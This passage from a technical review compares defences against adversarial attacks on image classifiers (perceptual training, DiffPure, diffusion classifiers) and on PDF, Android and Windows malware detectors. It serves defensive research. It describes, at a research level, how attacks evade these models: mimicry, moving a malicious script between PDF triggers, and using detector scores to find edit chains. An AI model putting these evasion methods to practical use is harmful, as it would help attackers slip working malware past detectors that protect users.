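| Perceptual, 1 | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |
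| Perceptual, 0.5, with penalty | 85.1 | 31.4 | 37.1 | 44.9 | 24.9 | 29.7 |

(The fourth attack is recoloring. In the "worst of four" column, a model gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four attacks.)

With a training distance of 1, the perceptual model outperformed a model trained on all four test attacks and took about a quarter of the time to train. It also resisted warping better than a model trained on warping, which scored 53.9%. On ImageNet-100, the best perceptual model classified 32.5% of images correctly under the worst of five attacks, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L∞ training.

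Dai and colleagues object that these attacks were not really unforeseen, because the perceptual attack is stronger than any attack in the test and contains a large portion of them. Laidlaw and colleagues' own measurements support this, since nearly every image vulnerable to an L2 or warping attack was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack. Laidlaw and colleagues present this overlap as a strength of their method.

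Defenders want to train against as wide a range of attacks as possible, so a training set that covers warping without their having to think of it is useful. But the tests are then little evidence of how the defense handles attacks outside the set, such as a conspicuous sticker on a road sign, which Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge their threat model excludes.

The table also suggests that coverage doesn't fully explain the results. At a training distance of 0.5, perceptual training was barely better against warping than L∞ training. Doubling the distance raised accuracy against warping from 5.8% to 64.5%, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 15 points. We would expect that gain if the larger set included the warps, but the feature penalty achieved much of the same gain without enlarging the set. No model did well against the perceptual attack itself, so none is guaranteed to resist every distortion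 inside the set.

Measured resistance also depends on which distance is used to limit the attacker. *R-LPIPS* (2023) introduces a version of LPIPS that is harder to fool and uses it to set this limit. Perceptually trained models had some resistance to attacks limited by the original LPIPS but were highly vulnerable to attacks limited by the new version. A limit in one distance has no exact equivalent in another, so part of the drop may come from the attacks being larger.

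### Cleaning the image with a diffusion model

A defender can also avoid training on attacks. A *diffusion model* learns to generate images by removing noise step by step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one in a filter called DiffPure. The filter adds enough random noise to each incoming image to hide the attacker's changes but not the object in the picture. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

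The training doesn't use any attacks, but the defender still has to choose how much noise to add. The best amount was higher for warping than for either pixel attack, so a defender who doesn't know the attack can't set it perfectly.

In the original results on CIFAR-10, DiffPure classified 70.0% of images correctly under L∞ attacks, 70.9% under L2 attacks of radius 1 and 55.0% under warping, while a perceptually trained model scored 30.2%, 34.9% and 46.4%. DiffPure even beat models trained specifically on L∞ attacks, whose best comparable result was about 65%.

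These figures are now out of date. DiffPure is difficult to attack properly because the attacker has to trace the gradient back through dozens of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory, and because the random noise makes that gradient different every time. Nie and colleagues saved memory by reconstructing the gradient from the solution to a second equation, and averaged it over 20 random draws.

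Three stronger evaluations found similar L∞ robust accuracy for DiffPure, well below the headline figure of 70.64%. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports 46.88%. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) and *ADBM* (2024), which used full-gradient attacks, report 46.84% and 45.83%, respectively. These results put DiffPure well behind adversarial training on the L∞ attack.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured how much of DiffPure's protection comes from its random noise. When they let the attacker know exactly which noise DiffPure would add, accuracy under L∞ attacks fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. Averaging over many draws of the noise, the usual way of handling randomness, had lowered it only to 59.3%. Most of DiffPure's apparent robustness therefore came from the attacker not knowing the noise.

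Whether this test is fair is debatable, because a real attacker can't know the noise in advance but can often try again. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that testing each attacked image only once understates the risk from repeated attempts. The fixed-noise figure understates the defense's robustness in a system that allows one attempt, and the original figure overstates it in a system that allows many.

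The remaining 23.7% looks like real protection. Liu and Wei attribute it to the filter shrinking the attacker's changes before they reach the classifier. With the noise held fixed, slightly different versions of an image went in within a radius of 1.0 and came out within a radius of 0.24. More noise increased both the shrinking and the robustness, which rose from 0.1% with 10 noise steps to 35.3% with 150. This fits the theory of Dai and colleagues that an attacker can do less damage when all the versions of an input produce similar features. It does not fit the suggestion by Nie and colleagues that the filter recovers the clean image, since the filter's output was further from the original than the attacked image was, at an average L2 distance of about 3.6 compared with 1.1.

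### Using the diffusion model as the classifier

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, argue that DiffPure's weak point is the ordinary classifier behind the filter. They replace it with a diffusion model that can denoise an image on the assumption that it shows a given class, such as cat or truck. Their method adds noise to the input, uses the model to predict that noise under each assumption, and chooses the class with the smallest average error. Their full system first adjusts the image slightly to make it more typical according to the diffusion model.

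Their comparison on 512 CIFAR-10 images also includes newer adversarially trained models, which learned from large numbers of generated pictures.

| Defense | No attack | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ training with generated images | 93.4 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 2.9 |
| L2 training with generated images | 95.9 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 5.1 |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 75.6 | 47.1 | 64.1 | 39.7 |
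| DiffPure | 91.0 | 44.5 | 72.7 | 12.9 |
| Diffusion classifier, no adjustment | 93.6 | 35.9 | 77.0 | 93.6 |
| Diffusion classifier, full system | 89.9 | 75.7 | 82.0 | 89.5 |

The first row is the clearest evidence in this literature on whether progress against a stand-in carries over to other attacks. Years of improvement against L∞ attacks did not improve accuracy under warping. Laidlaw and colleagues' L∞-trained model had 49.0% accuracy under L∞ attacks and 4.8% under warping. The newer and much larger model has 70.9% under L∞ attacks and 2.9% under warping.

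DiffPure's accuracy against warping fell from 55.0% in the original study to 12.9% here, a bigger drop than for either pixel attack. The two studies used different classifiers, but weak testing seems to have inflated DiffPure's reported resistance to unseen attacks even more than its L∞ result.

The diffusion classifier has the best L∞ and warping figures in the table, but the warping figure may be misleading. Without the adjustment step, the warping attack didn't lower accuracy at all, although L∞ attacks cut the same model to 35.9%. The model may be immune to slight warping, or the attack may have failed to search properly, as happened with Tramèr and Boneh's digit classifier.

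Chen and colleagues checked for this problem with L∞ attacks. They usually approximate the gradient through the adjustment step, so they compared the approximation with the exact gradient on a simplified version of the system. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 69.9% and 69.5%. They also found that the gradient varied little between random draws, unlike DiffPure's. These are good signs, but they don't confirm the result for warping, which needs an independent test with an attack designed for this classifier.

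Chen and colleagues also report that a theoretically optimal diffusion classifier resists every L∞ and L2 attack they tried, but this model has perfectly fitted the test images as well as the training images. It can therefore recognize an attacked picture by its closeness to the stored original, which no real system can do with a picture it has never seen.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training continues to improve against the attacks it trains on. The adversarially trained models that Nie and colleagues tested in 2022 on the full 1,000-class ImageNet had between 27% and 39% accuracy under L∞ attacks of radius 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists a newer model with 56.0% accuracy under the same kind of attack and 76.8% on unattacked images. These numbers measure resistance only to the stand-in attack, and Chen and colleagues'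 results for warping are a reason not to infer resistance to other distortions from them.

Work on purification often uses "unseen" in a narrow sense. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests filters tuned on L∞ attacks against L1 and L2 attacks, which are also small pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, it reports 44.3% accuracy for DiffPure under L1 attacks and 60.8% under L2 attacks of radius 1. ADBM, a filter tuned on L∞ attacks, reaches 49.6% and 63.3%, and the paper's own best filter does better than both. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, DiffPure's accuracy is only 13.5% and 27.5%. The comparison does not include fog, snow or warping.

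Random noise also continues to inflate results. A 2025 defense by Yagoda and colleagues, which puts a small classifier on top of a diffusion model's internal features, had a reported accuracy of 46.0% under attack. When *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) re-tested it with a simple attack that averages over the noise, its accuracy fell to 17.3%. The same paper finds that diffusion features need adversarial training to be competitive.

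The most damaging results for purification come from an attack designed to defeat it. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) prove that an attacker who follows the gradient ends up steering the diffusion model itself, so the "cleaned" image carries the attack to the classifier. Their attack also makes smooth changes across broad areas of the image, limited by perceptual similarity instead of pixel distance. Denoising has trouble removing these changes because they resemble the natural variation in photographs.

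*TARO* (2026) tested two standard diffusion filters against this attack on CIFAR-10, and both had 0.0% accuracy. Two other filters, which search for a clean version of each image instead of running a fixed denoising routine, were substantially more accurate. The test used only 64 images because the attack is slow to run. One of the two better filters is TARO's own method, and DiffPure also looked strong when only its designers had tried to break it.

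## Can malware detectors be hardened by editing feature vectors instead of files?

Unlike an edited image, an edited row of malware features may not correspond to any working file. Tong and colleagues tested whether training on such rows, a form of adversarial training, still protects PDF detectors from attackers who edit real files, and others have since run similar tests on Android and Windows malware. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) compared four defenses and found that all but adversarial training worked less well on malware than on images.

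### From a PDF to a row of numbers

A PDF's body is a collection of objects, such as pages, fonts and scripts, that refer to one another. A parser can arrange them as a tree, which gives each object a path, much like a file in nested folders. For example, the path /OpenAction/JS leads to a script that runs when someone opens the document. Each of SL2013's 6,087 yes-or-no entries records whether a PDF contains one common path.

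Flipping these entries freely can produce rows that match no possible file, or rows that describe harmless files. For example, the attack can switch off /Names and leave /Names/JavaScript on, but any file that contains the path /Names/JavaScript also contains /Names. If the attack switches off every entry that involves a script, the row may match an ordinary invoice, and the detector then learns to label that invoice malicious.

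The row also leaves out a lot of what is in the file. Two files with different scripts can produce the same row, and a script whose path isn't among the 6,087 doesn't appear in it.

### Training on flipped features

Tong and colleagues' stand-in attack starts with the row of a malicious file, *x*ₘ, and searches for a row *x* that minimizes

$$Q(x)=f(x)+\lambda\sum_i (x_i-x_{M,i})^2 .$$

*f*(*x*) is the detector's score, which is above zero for files it classifies as malicious. When the entries are zeros and ones, the sum is the number of flips, so λ is the penalty for each flip. At λ = 0.005, a flip helps the attacker only if it lowers the score by more than 0.005. A smaller λ makes the attacker stronger.

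Tong and colleagues applied this attack to four detectors: SL2013, Hidost and two versions of PDFRate. Hidost is a later version of SL2013 that merges paths with similar meanings, leaving 961 features. PDFRate uses 135 facts about a file's content and metadata, such as its size and how often certain keywords appear. One version of PDFRate uses the actual numbers, and the other records only whether each number is zero.

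The validation test used two copies of each detector, one hardened with the stand-in attack and the other with EvadeML. EvadeML then attacked both copies using 100 malicious PDFs kept out of training. The table gives the percentage of these files that EvadeML failed to get past the detector.

| Detector | Not hardened | Trained on feature edits | Trained on feature edits, conserved features fixed | Trained on EvadeML |
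|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, actual numbers | 2 | 100 | – | 96 |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no | 100 | 100 | 100 | Not needed |

For the two detectors that use paths, plain feature-space training helped a lot but fell well short of training on EvadeML, closing 58% of the gap for SL2013 and 71% for Hidost. For the version of PDFRate with numeric features, it worked at least as well as training on EvadeML. Tong and colleagues conclude that the choice of features matters a great deal, but they don't isolate the reason. The version of PDFRate with binary features resisted EvadeML without hardening, which suggests that EvadeML beat the numeric version by changing how much of something a file contained, not whether the file contained it.

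Feature-space training also made the detectors somewhat less accurate on ordinary files. The chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one, a common measure of accuracy, stayed at about 99% or better. But at false-positive rates below about 1%, Hidost and the version of PDFRate that uses actual numbers caught noticeably fewer malicious files after this training. Training on EvadeML had little or no such effect. Low false-positive rates matter because a company that scans 100,000 harmless PDFs a day gets 1,000 false alarms even at a rate of 1%.

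Tong and colleagues measured robustness at each detector's default threshold, not at a common false-positive rate, so part of the gain from feature-space training may come from detectors flagging more files as malicious, whether or not they are.

### Fixing the features that the malware needs

Tong and colleagues improved the stand-in by barring it from changing *conserved features*, which an attacker can't change on their own without breaking the malicious function. They found these features in three steps:

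1. Delete the objects at each path of a malicious PDF in turn and open the result in a sandbox. If the file still misbehaves, that path is not conserved.
2. For each path that remains, replace its object with one from a harmless PDF and run the file again. If it still misbehaves, drop the path.
3. Combine the lists from many malicious files. Drop a path, along with any paths that depend on it, if the files that didn't need it outnumber those that did by at least three to one.

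This left 8 conserved features for SL2013, 7 for Hidost and 4 for the yes-or-no version of PDFRate. Half of SL2013's features involve JavaScript, and the others include /Pages and /OpenAction. The list doesn't depend on how the detector weighs its features, so the defender needs the sandbox once rather than in every round of training.

With these few entries held constant, robustness rose from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost. Both detectors also did better at low false-positive rates than after plain feature-space training. A likely reason for the improvement is that the unrestricted attack can erase every sign of malice from a row, and the detector can learn to catch such a row only by also flagging harmless files. When the conserved entries don't change, each attacked row still contains some evidence that the detector can learn to use.

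Ordinary statistics would not have singled out these features. When Tong and colleagues trained a version of SL2013 to select the 8 most useful features, only 3 were conserved, and it had to select 510 to include all 8 conserved features. Many features that distinguish malicious files in a dataset, such as a missing author name, are there only because the attacker was lazy, and are easy to change.

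The conserved features alone are also not enough for a detector. A detector that used only SL2013's 8 conserved features stopped every EvadeML attack, but it missed 11% of ordinary malicious files at a false-positive rate of 4%.

Results can depend heavily on the exact list of features held fixed. When Tong and colleagues held only the JavaScript features fixed, as a human expert might, SL2013's robustness rose further, from 87% to 100%, but Hidost's fell from 100% to 53%. They do not establish how much small changes to the list matter.

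The improved stand-in also finds conserved features with a search much like EvadeML, the attack it was supposed to replace. Both delete and replace objects and test the result in a sandbox, so EvadeML will have trouble removing any path that survives the search. Tests with other attacks are better evidence that the method works more generally.

### Attacks of other kinds

Tong and colleagues ran five more attacks against the hardened detectors, and this time the ones trained on EvadeML often did worse than the ones trained on feature edits.

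The biggest difference was against MalGAN, which trains a neural network to add features to a malicious file's feature vector until it looks harmless. Detectors trained on EvadeML fell to 0% robustness in most cases, while those trained on feature edits with the conserved features held fixed stayed at 100% in every case.

MalGAN, however, edits feature vectors rather than files. Tong and colleagues count it as realistic because someone could add the corresponding objects to a PDF, but they didn't build the PDFs. MalGAN also resembles the stand-in more than EvadeML does. The stand-in can add any feature that isn't conserved, so training on it covered most of the single changes MalGAN makes, though the stand-in tends to make fewer changes because each flip is penalized.

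The attacks that used real files gave less extreme results in the same direction:

- Mimicry makes a malicious PDF resemble a harmless one and did little damage. A stronger version, Mimicry+, copies the PDFs that the detector considers most harmless. It got most files past PDFRate with actual numbers after training on EvadeML, but the versions trained on feature edits held up.
- Reverse Mimicry plants a malicious script in a harmless PDF. It defeated most of the detectors trained on EvadeML. It also got some files past SL2013 and Hidost after training with conserved features, because the script's path wasn't among the features they check.
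- A custom attack exploited a flaw in how PDFRate reads a file, which hid the conserved features from it. A detector that used only those features caught none of the files, and PDFRate with actual numbers caught 30% after training on EvadeML. Both versions of PDFRate caught all of them after plain feature-space training, and the yes-or-no version caught 98% after training with the conserved features fixed.

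The hardened detector caught nearly all the files in the custom attack that lacked the conserved features, so it had learned to use other evidence as well.

The feature-space attack probably also supplied many more training examples than EvadeML, because Tong and colleagues seem to have applied the limit of 40 files per round only to EvadeML. Some of the weakness of the detectors trained on EvadeML may come from having fewer examples rather than from training on a real attack.

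The study covers one file type and detectors that were already several years old. With 100 test files, a score of 87% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 92%. The improvement from 62% is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences between 96%, 98% and 100% could be.

### Android apps

*Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger, Dvir and colleagues, 2022) ran the same comparison on Android malware and got much worse results for feature-space training. An Android app contains compiled code and a manifest, which lists details such as the permissions the app requests. The Drebin detector records which of many items appear in the code or manifest. Drebin-DNN feeds the same features to a neural network. MaMaDroid instead estimates how likely code in one part of an app is to call code in another.

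Berger and colleagues hardened one copy of each detector with Tong and colleagues' feature-space attack and another with an attack on real apps. The table gives the percentage of 100 attacked apps that each detector caught.

| Detector | Attack on real apps | Not hardened | Trained on feature edits | Trained on the real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Encodes suspicious calls and addresses | 65 | 80 | 90 |
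| Drebin | Disguises permission requests | 42 | 53 | 88 |
| Drebin-DNN | Disguises permission requests | 61 | 50 | 88 |
| MaMaDroid | Moves code around at random | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| MaMaDroid | Moves code around using statistics on apps | 0 | 0 | 96 |

Feature-space training did not improve MaMaDroid and made Drebin-DNN worse at detecting disguised permission requests. A second feature-space attack, which adds random noise to the features, also left MaMaDroid at 0%.

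MaMaDroid failed because training used feature vectors that no app could produce and missed the changes that the real attack makes. Moving code from one part of an app to another shifts many of the call probabilities together, while the stand-in changed one at a time in steps of 0.01. Changing a single probability also breaks the rule that the probabilities of all calls from a given part must add up to one.

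Berger and colleagues let the stand-in attack change any feature, so these results don't test Tong and colleagues' improved method. Holding conserved features fixed might have helped Drebin, which uses yes-or-no features. It's less clear how to apply the idea to MaMaDroid, since Tong and colleagues define conserved features only for yes-or-no features.

Berger and colleagues also found that training on one real attack usually helped against another if both changed the same part of the app. Training Drebin on disguised permissions raised its detection of a randomized version of that attack by 42 percentage points, and of encoded calls by 15. Training it on an attack that encrypts text in the code raised detection of disguised permissions by only 9 points and did not improve detection of the randomized version. Training it on encoded calls raised detection of disguised permissions by 33 points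 and of the randomized version by 24, perhaps because the encoded-call attack also writes to the manifest. But training Drebin-DNN on either code attack lowered its detection of both permission attacks by 5 to 7 points.

Overall, training on real attacks transferred better here than in Tong and colleagues' study, but the test was also easier. The Android attackers knew which features the detector used but didn't look at its output, which EvadeML, MalGAN and Mimicry+ all use to improve their attacks.

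### Limiting edits to what a program allows

Later work has kept the speed of feature-space attacks but allowed only edits that a real program could produce. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) hardened a type of detector used in a commercial antivirus product. The detector reads a sandbox's report on what a Windows program did, such as which files it opened and which commands it ran.

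The attack can add entries to the report and replace most existing ones, but it can't remove any, because removing behavior might require rewriting the program. It also can't replace the system functions the program uses. If it renames a file in one part of the report, it has to use the new name everywhere. An agent learns by trial and error which edits to make, and the defender retrains the detector on the results for 15 rounds.

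Before hardening, the agent got 73.8% of malicious reports past the detector with up to 1,000 edits. Training the detector on unrestricted changes that followed its gradient lowered this only to 72.2%. Training it on permitted edits lowered the rate to 0%, or 1.6% when the agent could make 2,000 edits, and did not reduce accuracy on unattacked programs.

Both defenses used altered reports rather than altered programs, so the large difference comes from which edits they allowed and how they searched for them. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues estimate that running every modified program in a sandbox would have taken about 7 years on their equipment, compared with 45 hours for editing reports. They checked by hand, on a few real programs, that the edits were possible and left the malware working.

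The 0% figure comes from a new agent trained against the finished detector, but this agent had the same list of edits as the agent used in training, and the malware came from only three families. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also prove that a detector's robustness to a given list of edits is determined by the best possible attacker's success rate. A trained agent may not be the best possible attacker, so its failure doesn't show that every attacker would fail.

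Training on real files has problems besides the time it takes. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that an attack may fail to disguise a given malicious file, so the defender can't control how many training examples the attack yields or how varied they are. According to *DroidBreaker* (2026), reliably producing modified Android apps that build and still work was an unsolved problem. Its method uses gradients to choose among edits to real apps while accounting for the edits' side effects, which could reduce the speed advantage of editing feature vectors.

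A 2025 competition tested Android detectors against feature-space and problem-space attacks, and required a false-positive rate of no more than 1%. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe the winning detector in *DeepTrust*. They trained its neural networks on feature edits that would not break the app. For example, the attack could add an unused permission but couldn't remove one that the app needs.

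DeepTrust's detection rate beat those of its rivals by up to 266% under feature-space attack and by up to 217% when the attacker modified real apps without knowing the detector or its features. This is encouraging evidence that training on restricted feature edits can prepare a detector for modified apps. But these margins are relative, so a detection rate of 31.7% would beat one of 10% by 217%. DeepTrust also passes each app through a sequence of differently trained networks, so its advantage can't be attributed to its training attack alone.

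### New attackers and new edits

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos et al., 2026) is the most thorough recent test, covering seven Android detectors. Its attacks copy fragments of code from harmless apps into malicious ones. The features each fragment adds are known in advance, so the attacks can edit feature vectors directly and still make only changes that correspond to real apps.

McFadden and colleagues compared two ways of choosing fragments. APG, which Pierazzi and colleagues introduced, always picks the fragment that lowers the detector's score the most. REPLICANT learns a strategy by trial and error and tries many combinations as it learns. They hardened each detector for 15 rounds with one of these attacks, then tested it against both, giving the attacks full access to the detector. In another experiment, they gave the defender only half the fragments. The table shows average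 attack success rates in percent, so lower is better for the defender.

| Attack used in training | APG | REPLICANT | REPLICANT, defender and attacker have the same half | REPLICANT, defender has half and attacker has all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APG | 35.6 | 62.4 | 49.5 | 96.1 |
| REPLICANT | 16.3 | 9.9 | 8.7 | 91.3 |

On average, training on REPLICANT protected the detectors from APG better than training on APG itself. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to REPLICANT's greater variety, since APG keeps reusing a small set of fragments. After 15 rounds of training on APG, one simple linear detector still missed every app that APG modified. One exception to the average was a detector called HCC, which missed 51.2% of APG's apps after training on REPLICANT, slightly more than after training on APG.

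This protection almost disappeared when the attacker gained new code fragments to insert. REPLICANT's success rate rose from 8.7% to 91.3%, although the attacker was still copying harmless code into a malicious app. The detectors had apparently learned to discount the features that the familiar fragments add, and the new fragments added different ones. Knowing that two attacks both insert code is therefore not enough to predict whether training against one will protect against the other.

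A feature-space attack that can add any permissible feature might do better, because it doesn't depend on which fragments the defender has collected. McFadden and colleagues compared only detectors trained on particular fragments, so their results don't show whether it would.

Training on REPLICANT also lowered the detectors' average F1 score, which penalizes both missed malware and false alarms, from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month of testing. When McFadden and colleagues retrained the hardened detectors each month on new apps alone, the success rate of an attacker fixed in advance rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Including newly attacked samples in each update kept it at 0.6%.

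For attackers who can only add content, *More Is Never Less* (2026) instead uses a monotone detector, whose malware score can't fall when a file gains features. Adding new fragments therefore can't help the attacker, even if the defender has never seen them. The drawback is that the presence of a feature can never count as evidence that a file is harmless. The guarantee also doesn't cover attacks that hide or encode a file's existing content, as several of Berger and colleagues' attacks do.

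## Does protection against each basic edit protect against their combinations?

McFadden and colleagues' detectors failed against new code fragments, although the attacker was still only inserting code. A defender might do better by protecting against insertion of any kind. EvadeML and most other attacks on PDF detectors are chains of insertions and deletions. If a detector resisted every insertion and every deletion, perhaps it would also resist future attacks, since they would have to use the same operations. The same might be true of language models if new jailbreaks mostly recombine old techniques.

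The small effects of individual edits can add up. Suppose a detector flags any file that scores above zero, a malicious file scores 1.0, and no edit can lower the score by more than 0.4. The score is at least 0.6 after one edit and at least 0.2 after two, so the detector still catches the file. Three edits can lower it to −0.2, which lets the file through. Limiting the effect of each edit means the attacker needs three edits where one might have been enough, but the attacker can still evade the detector.

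Even this protection requires the limit of 0.4 to hold for files the attacker has already edited. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, call such a limit stability. If changing one feature moves the score by at most *c*, for every possible input, then changing *k* features moves it by at most *kc*. A detector that catches every known malicious file after any single edit may still have no such limit. For example, if it looked for either of two warning signs, removing one would barely change the score, but removing both would make the file look harmless.

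### Checking every permitted edit to a PDF

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, trained networks to resist insertions and deletions, then proved how well the networks resisted them. They measured the distance between two PDFs as the number of differing branches attached directly to the root of the object tree, such as /Pages or /OpenAction. Their data has 42 such branches. Adding one page or a thousand pages under /Pages counts as a distance of one, although it can switch on up to 1,195 of the detector's 3,514 yes-or-no features.

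The *insertion property* requires that nothing an attacker adds under any single branch can make a malicious PDF look harmless. The *deletion property* requires the same when the attacker removes all or part of any single branch. Both cover many edits that would break the malware, so they are stricter than necessary.

Testing every insertion under /Pages could mean trying 2¹¹⁹⁵ combinations. *Interval analysis* instead gives each feature that the attacker can change a range from 0 to 1 and calculates how far the network's output could move. For example, if one unit computes 2*a* − *b* + 0.5, where *a* is fixed at 1 and the attacker controls *b*, its output must lie between 1.5 and 2.5. The analysis passes these ranges from layer to layer until it has limits on the network's final scores. If the file counts as malicious even in the worst case, no permitted edit can get it past the detector,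 including edits that no existing attack would find.

The calculated ranges can be too wide. If two units both output *b* and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but treating the two as unrelated gives a range from −1 to 1. Chen and colleagues' version keeps track of shared inputs, which reduces this error without eliminating it. The percentage of files it verifies is therefore a minimum, and the detector may also resist attacks on other files. Combined edits can make such ranges less useful. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) applies similar methods to text and reports their limitations when an attacker both swaps and substitutes parts of the text.

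During training, Chen and colleagues add the worst loss within these ranges to the ordinary loss. The table gives the percentage of malicious test PDFs that each detector provably catches after every permitted edit.

| Detector | False positives | Deletion, one branch | Insertion, one branch | Deletion, two branches | Insertion, all branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07 | 90.25 | 0 | 49.82 | 0 |
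| Retrained on sample edits | 0.15 | 98.51 | 0 | 87.47 | 0 |
| Ensemble | 0.26 | 97.22 | 99.97 | 7.43 | 0 |
| Monotone detector, 100 trees | 1.78 | 7.67 | 99.04 | 0 | 99.04 |
| Verified training, deletion | 0.33 | 99.77 | 0 | 89.43 | 0 |
| Verified training, deletion and insertion | 0.56 | 99.68 | 91.86 | 85.28 | 0 |
| The same, plus insertion under all branches | 1.89 | 99.03 | 99.00 | 58.58 | 88.99 |

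The main model, in the second-to-last row, averages 92.27% over the first three properties and has 99.74% accuracy on ordinary files. Its false-positive rate is eight times that of the ordinary network.

Protection against one deletion carried over well to two deletions in some detectors and hardly at all in others. The ensemble runs a network on versions of the file, each with one branch removed, and flags the file if any version looks malicious. This works against single edits, but its verified figure falls from 97% to 7% when the attacker can delete from two branches. Some of that drop may come from ranges that are too wide.

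Protection did not carry over from deletion to insertion, and training on insertion alone lowered verified protection against one deletion from 90% to 46%. The main model has no verified protection against insertions under all branches. None of the properties covers an insertion combined with a deletion, though real attacks often combine them.

The second row shows why Chen and colleagues wanted proofs. They retrained this network on PDFs with whole branches added or removed, then attacked it by following its gradient. The network withstood the attack on 84.6% of files when the attacker could insert under one branch, and on 94.7% when the attacker could insert under all of them. An attacker with more freedom can't be weaker, so the second search must have missed evasions that the first one found. Interval analysis verified no files against either kind of insertion.

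### Attackers who ignore the limits

Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who could make any number of insertions and deletions. The strongest had full access to the network and edited feature vectors. After 200,000 iterations, the main model still caught 7.38% of the altered vectors, about 7 percentage points more than any of the other networks. The other 93% got through, but few such vectors can be turned into working malware. When the team converted 495 of them into real PDFs, no working malware evaded the main model, and the attack succeeded with only about 1% of files against the ordinary network.

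An improved version of EvadeML, which checks that each file still works, is a more realistic test. It needed at most two mutations per file against the ordinary network, six against the retrained network, seven against the ensemble and 43 against the main model. But it eventually got every file past all four.

Chen and colleagues then adapted the attack to the main model by spreading its edits over different branches, since the guarantees cover insertions in only one branch at a time and deletions in only two. This cut the median number of mutations needed from 11 to 8. They report that the adapted attack still needed 3.7 times as many mutations as an attack on the monotone detector. This ratio is lower than the earlier 21 mostly because the comparison is now with another hardened detector, facing an attack of its own, rather than an ordinary network.

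The attack on the monotone detector combines two basic edits. Adding content can't lower this detector's score, so the attacker moves the malicious script from one trigger in the PDF to another, which amounts to a deletion plus an insertion. After one such move, the detector caught only 29.7% of files. Chen and colleagues say that moves don't work against their main model because its two properties cover them, but those properties cover the deletion and the insertion only separately.

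The network in the last row of the table did best. An attack that combined moves with scattered edits still failed against it on 44% of files after three weeks, when the search had stalled.

The file an attack starts from also matters. Reverse Mimicry uses only insertion, yet it defeated the main model every time. It starts from a harmless file, and the properties cover only edits to malicious ones. The network in the last row caught 50.8% of the Reverse Mimicry files.

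### Is a more expensive attack good enough?

The 21-fold increase measures the length of the successful chain, not the work needed to find it. Chen and colleagues ran their attacks on one desktop computer with 32 virtual machines, and evading each model took between three days and two weeks. Two weeks for 495 files is about 40 minutes per file. That is little time for an attacker who needs only one file to get through, especially as the search runs unattended.

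How fast the number of tries grows with each added edit depends on what the attacker can see. Suppose there are 100 possible edits and only one set of three gets a file past the detector. An attacker who learns only whether the file passed may have to try all 161,700 sets of three. But if the detector reveals its score and the edits' effects on that score add up, the attacker can keep the best edit at each step and finish within 297 tries. Each extra step adds fewer than 100 tries. Hiding the score should therefore force attackers to make many more tries to find long chains of edits, although Chen and colleagues cite an earlier attack that succeeded using only the detector's pass-or-fail results.

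A short list of operations also makes their combinations easier to search. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTNAV*, combined four kinds of perturbation at six levels each, counting "none" as a level, for images, text and code. This gives 1,296 combinations, few enough for them to test every one. Their evolutionary search was up to 2.15 times faster than other search methods at finding the combinations that did the most damage for a given amount of distortion.

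Forcing an attacker to make more attempts is most useful when the attacker has to query the defender's own system, because the defender can limit the number of queries or notice thousands of similar files. It helps much less if the attacker has a copy of the detector.

Some properties hold no matter how many edits an attacker combines. A monotone detector, for example, resists any number of insertions. Chen, Liao and colleagues propose another such property for features that attackers can change cheaply: if the detector is highly confident that an input is malicious, no combination of changes to those features can reverse the verdict. The attacker then has to change something more expensive, provided that the defender has correctly judged which features are cheap. They trained a detector of Twitter spam accounts to satisfy five properties at once, which lowered its true-positive rate by 5.4%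 and raised its false-positive rate by 0.1%.

### Combined edits to images

Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, trained image classifiers on clean pictures and on pictures with one of six corruptions, such as blur, inverted colors or rotation, then tested them on 160 combinations. On single corruptions, accuracy was close to that of a model trained and tested on clean pictures. It was far above chance on pairs and fairly good on triples, but rarely above chance on five or six corruptions. Some of this decline is unavoidable because heavily corrupted pictures are hard for anyone to recognize. But the classifiers also lost accuracy on pairs of fully reversible corruptions, which destroy no information.

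Training the network to produce similar features for different corruptions of the same picture helped only a little. A network with a separate module to undo each corruption usually did better, but someone had to tell it which corruptions were present.

Tests on single edits therefore predict poorly how a defense handles combinations, though adding tests on pairs improves the prediction. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) used results for one and two perturbations to predict accuracy under three and four, with an aggregate error below 7%. Both studies used fixed corruptions, whereas an attacker would look for the worst combination.

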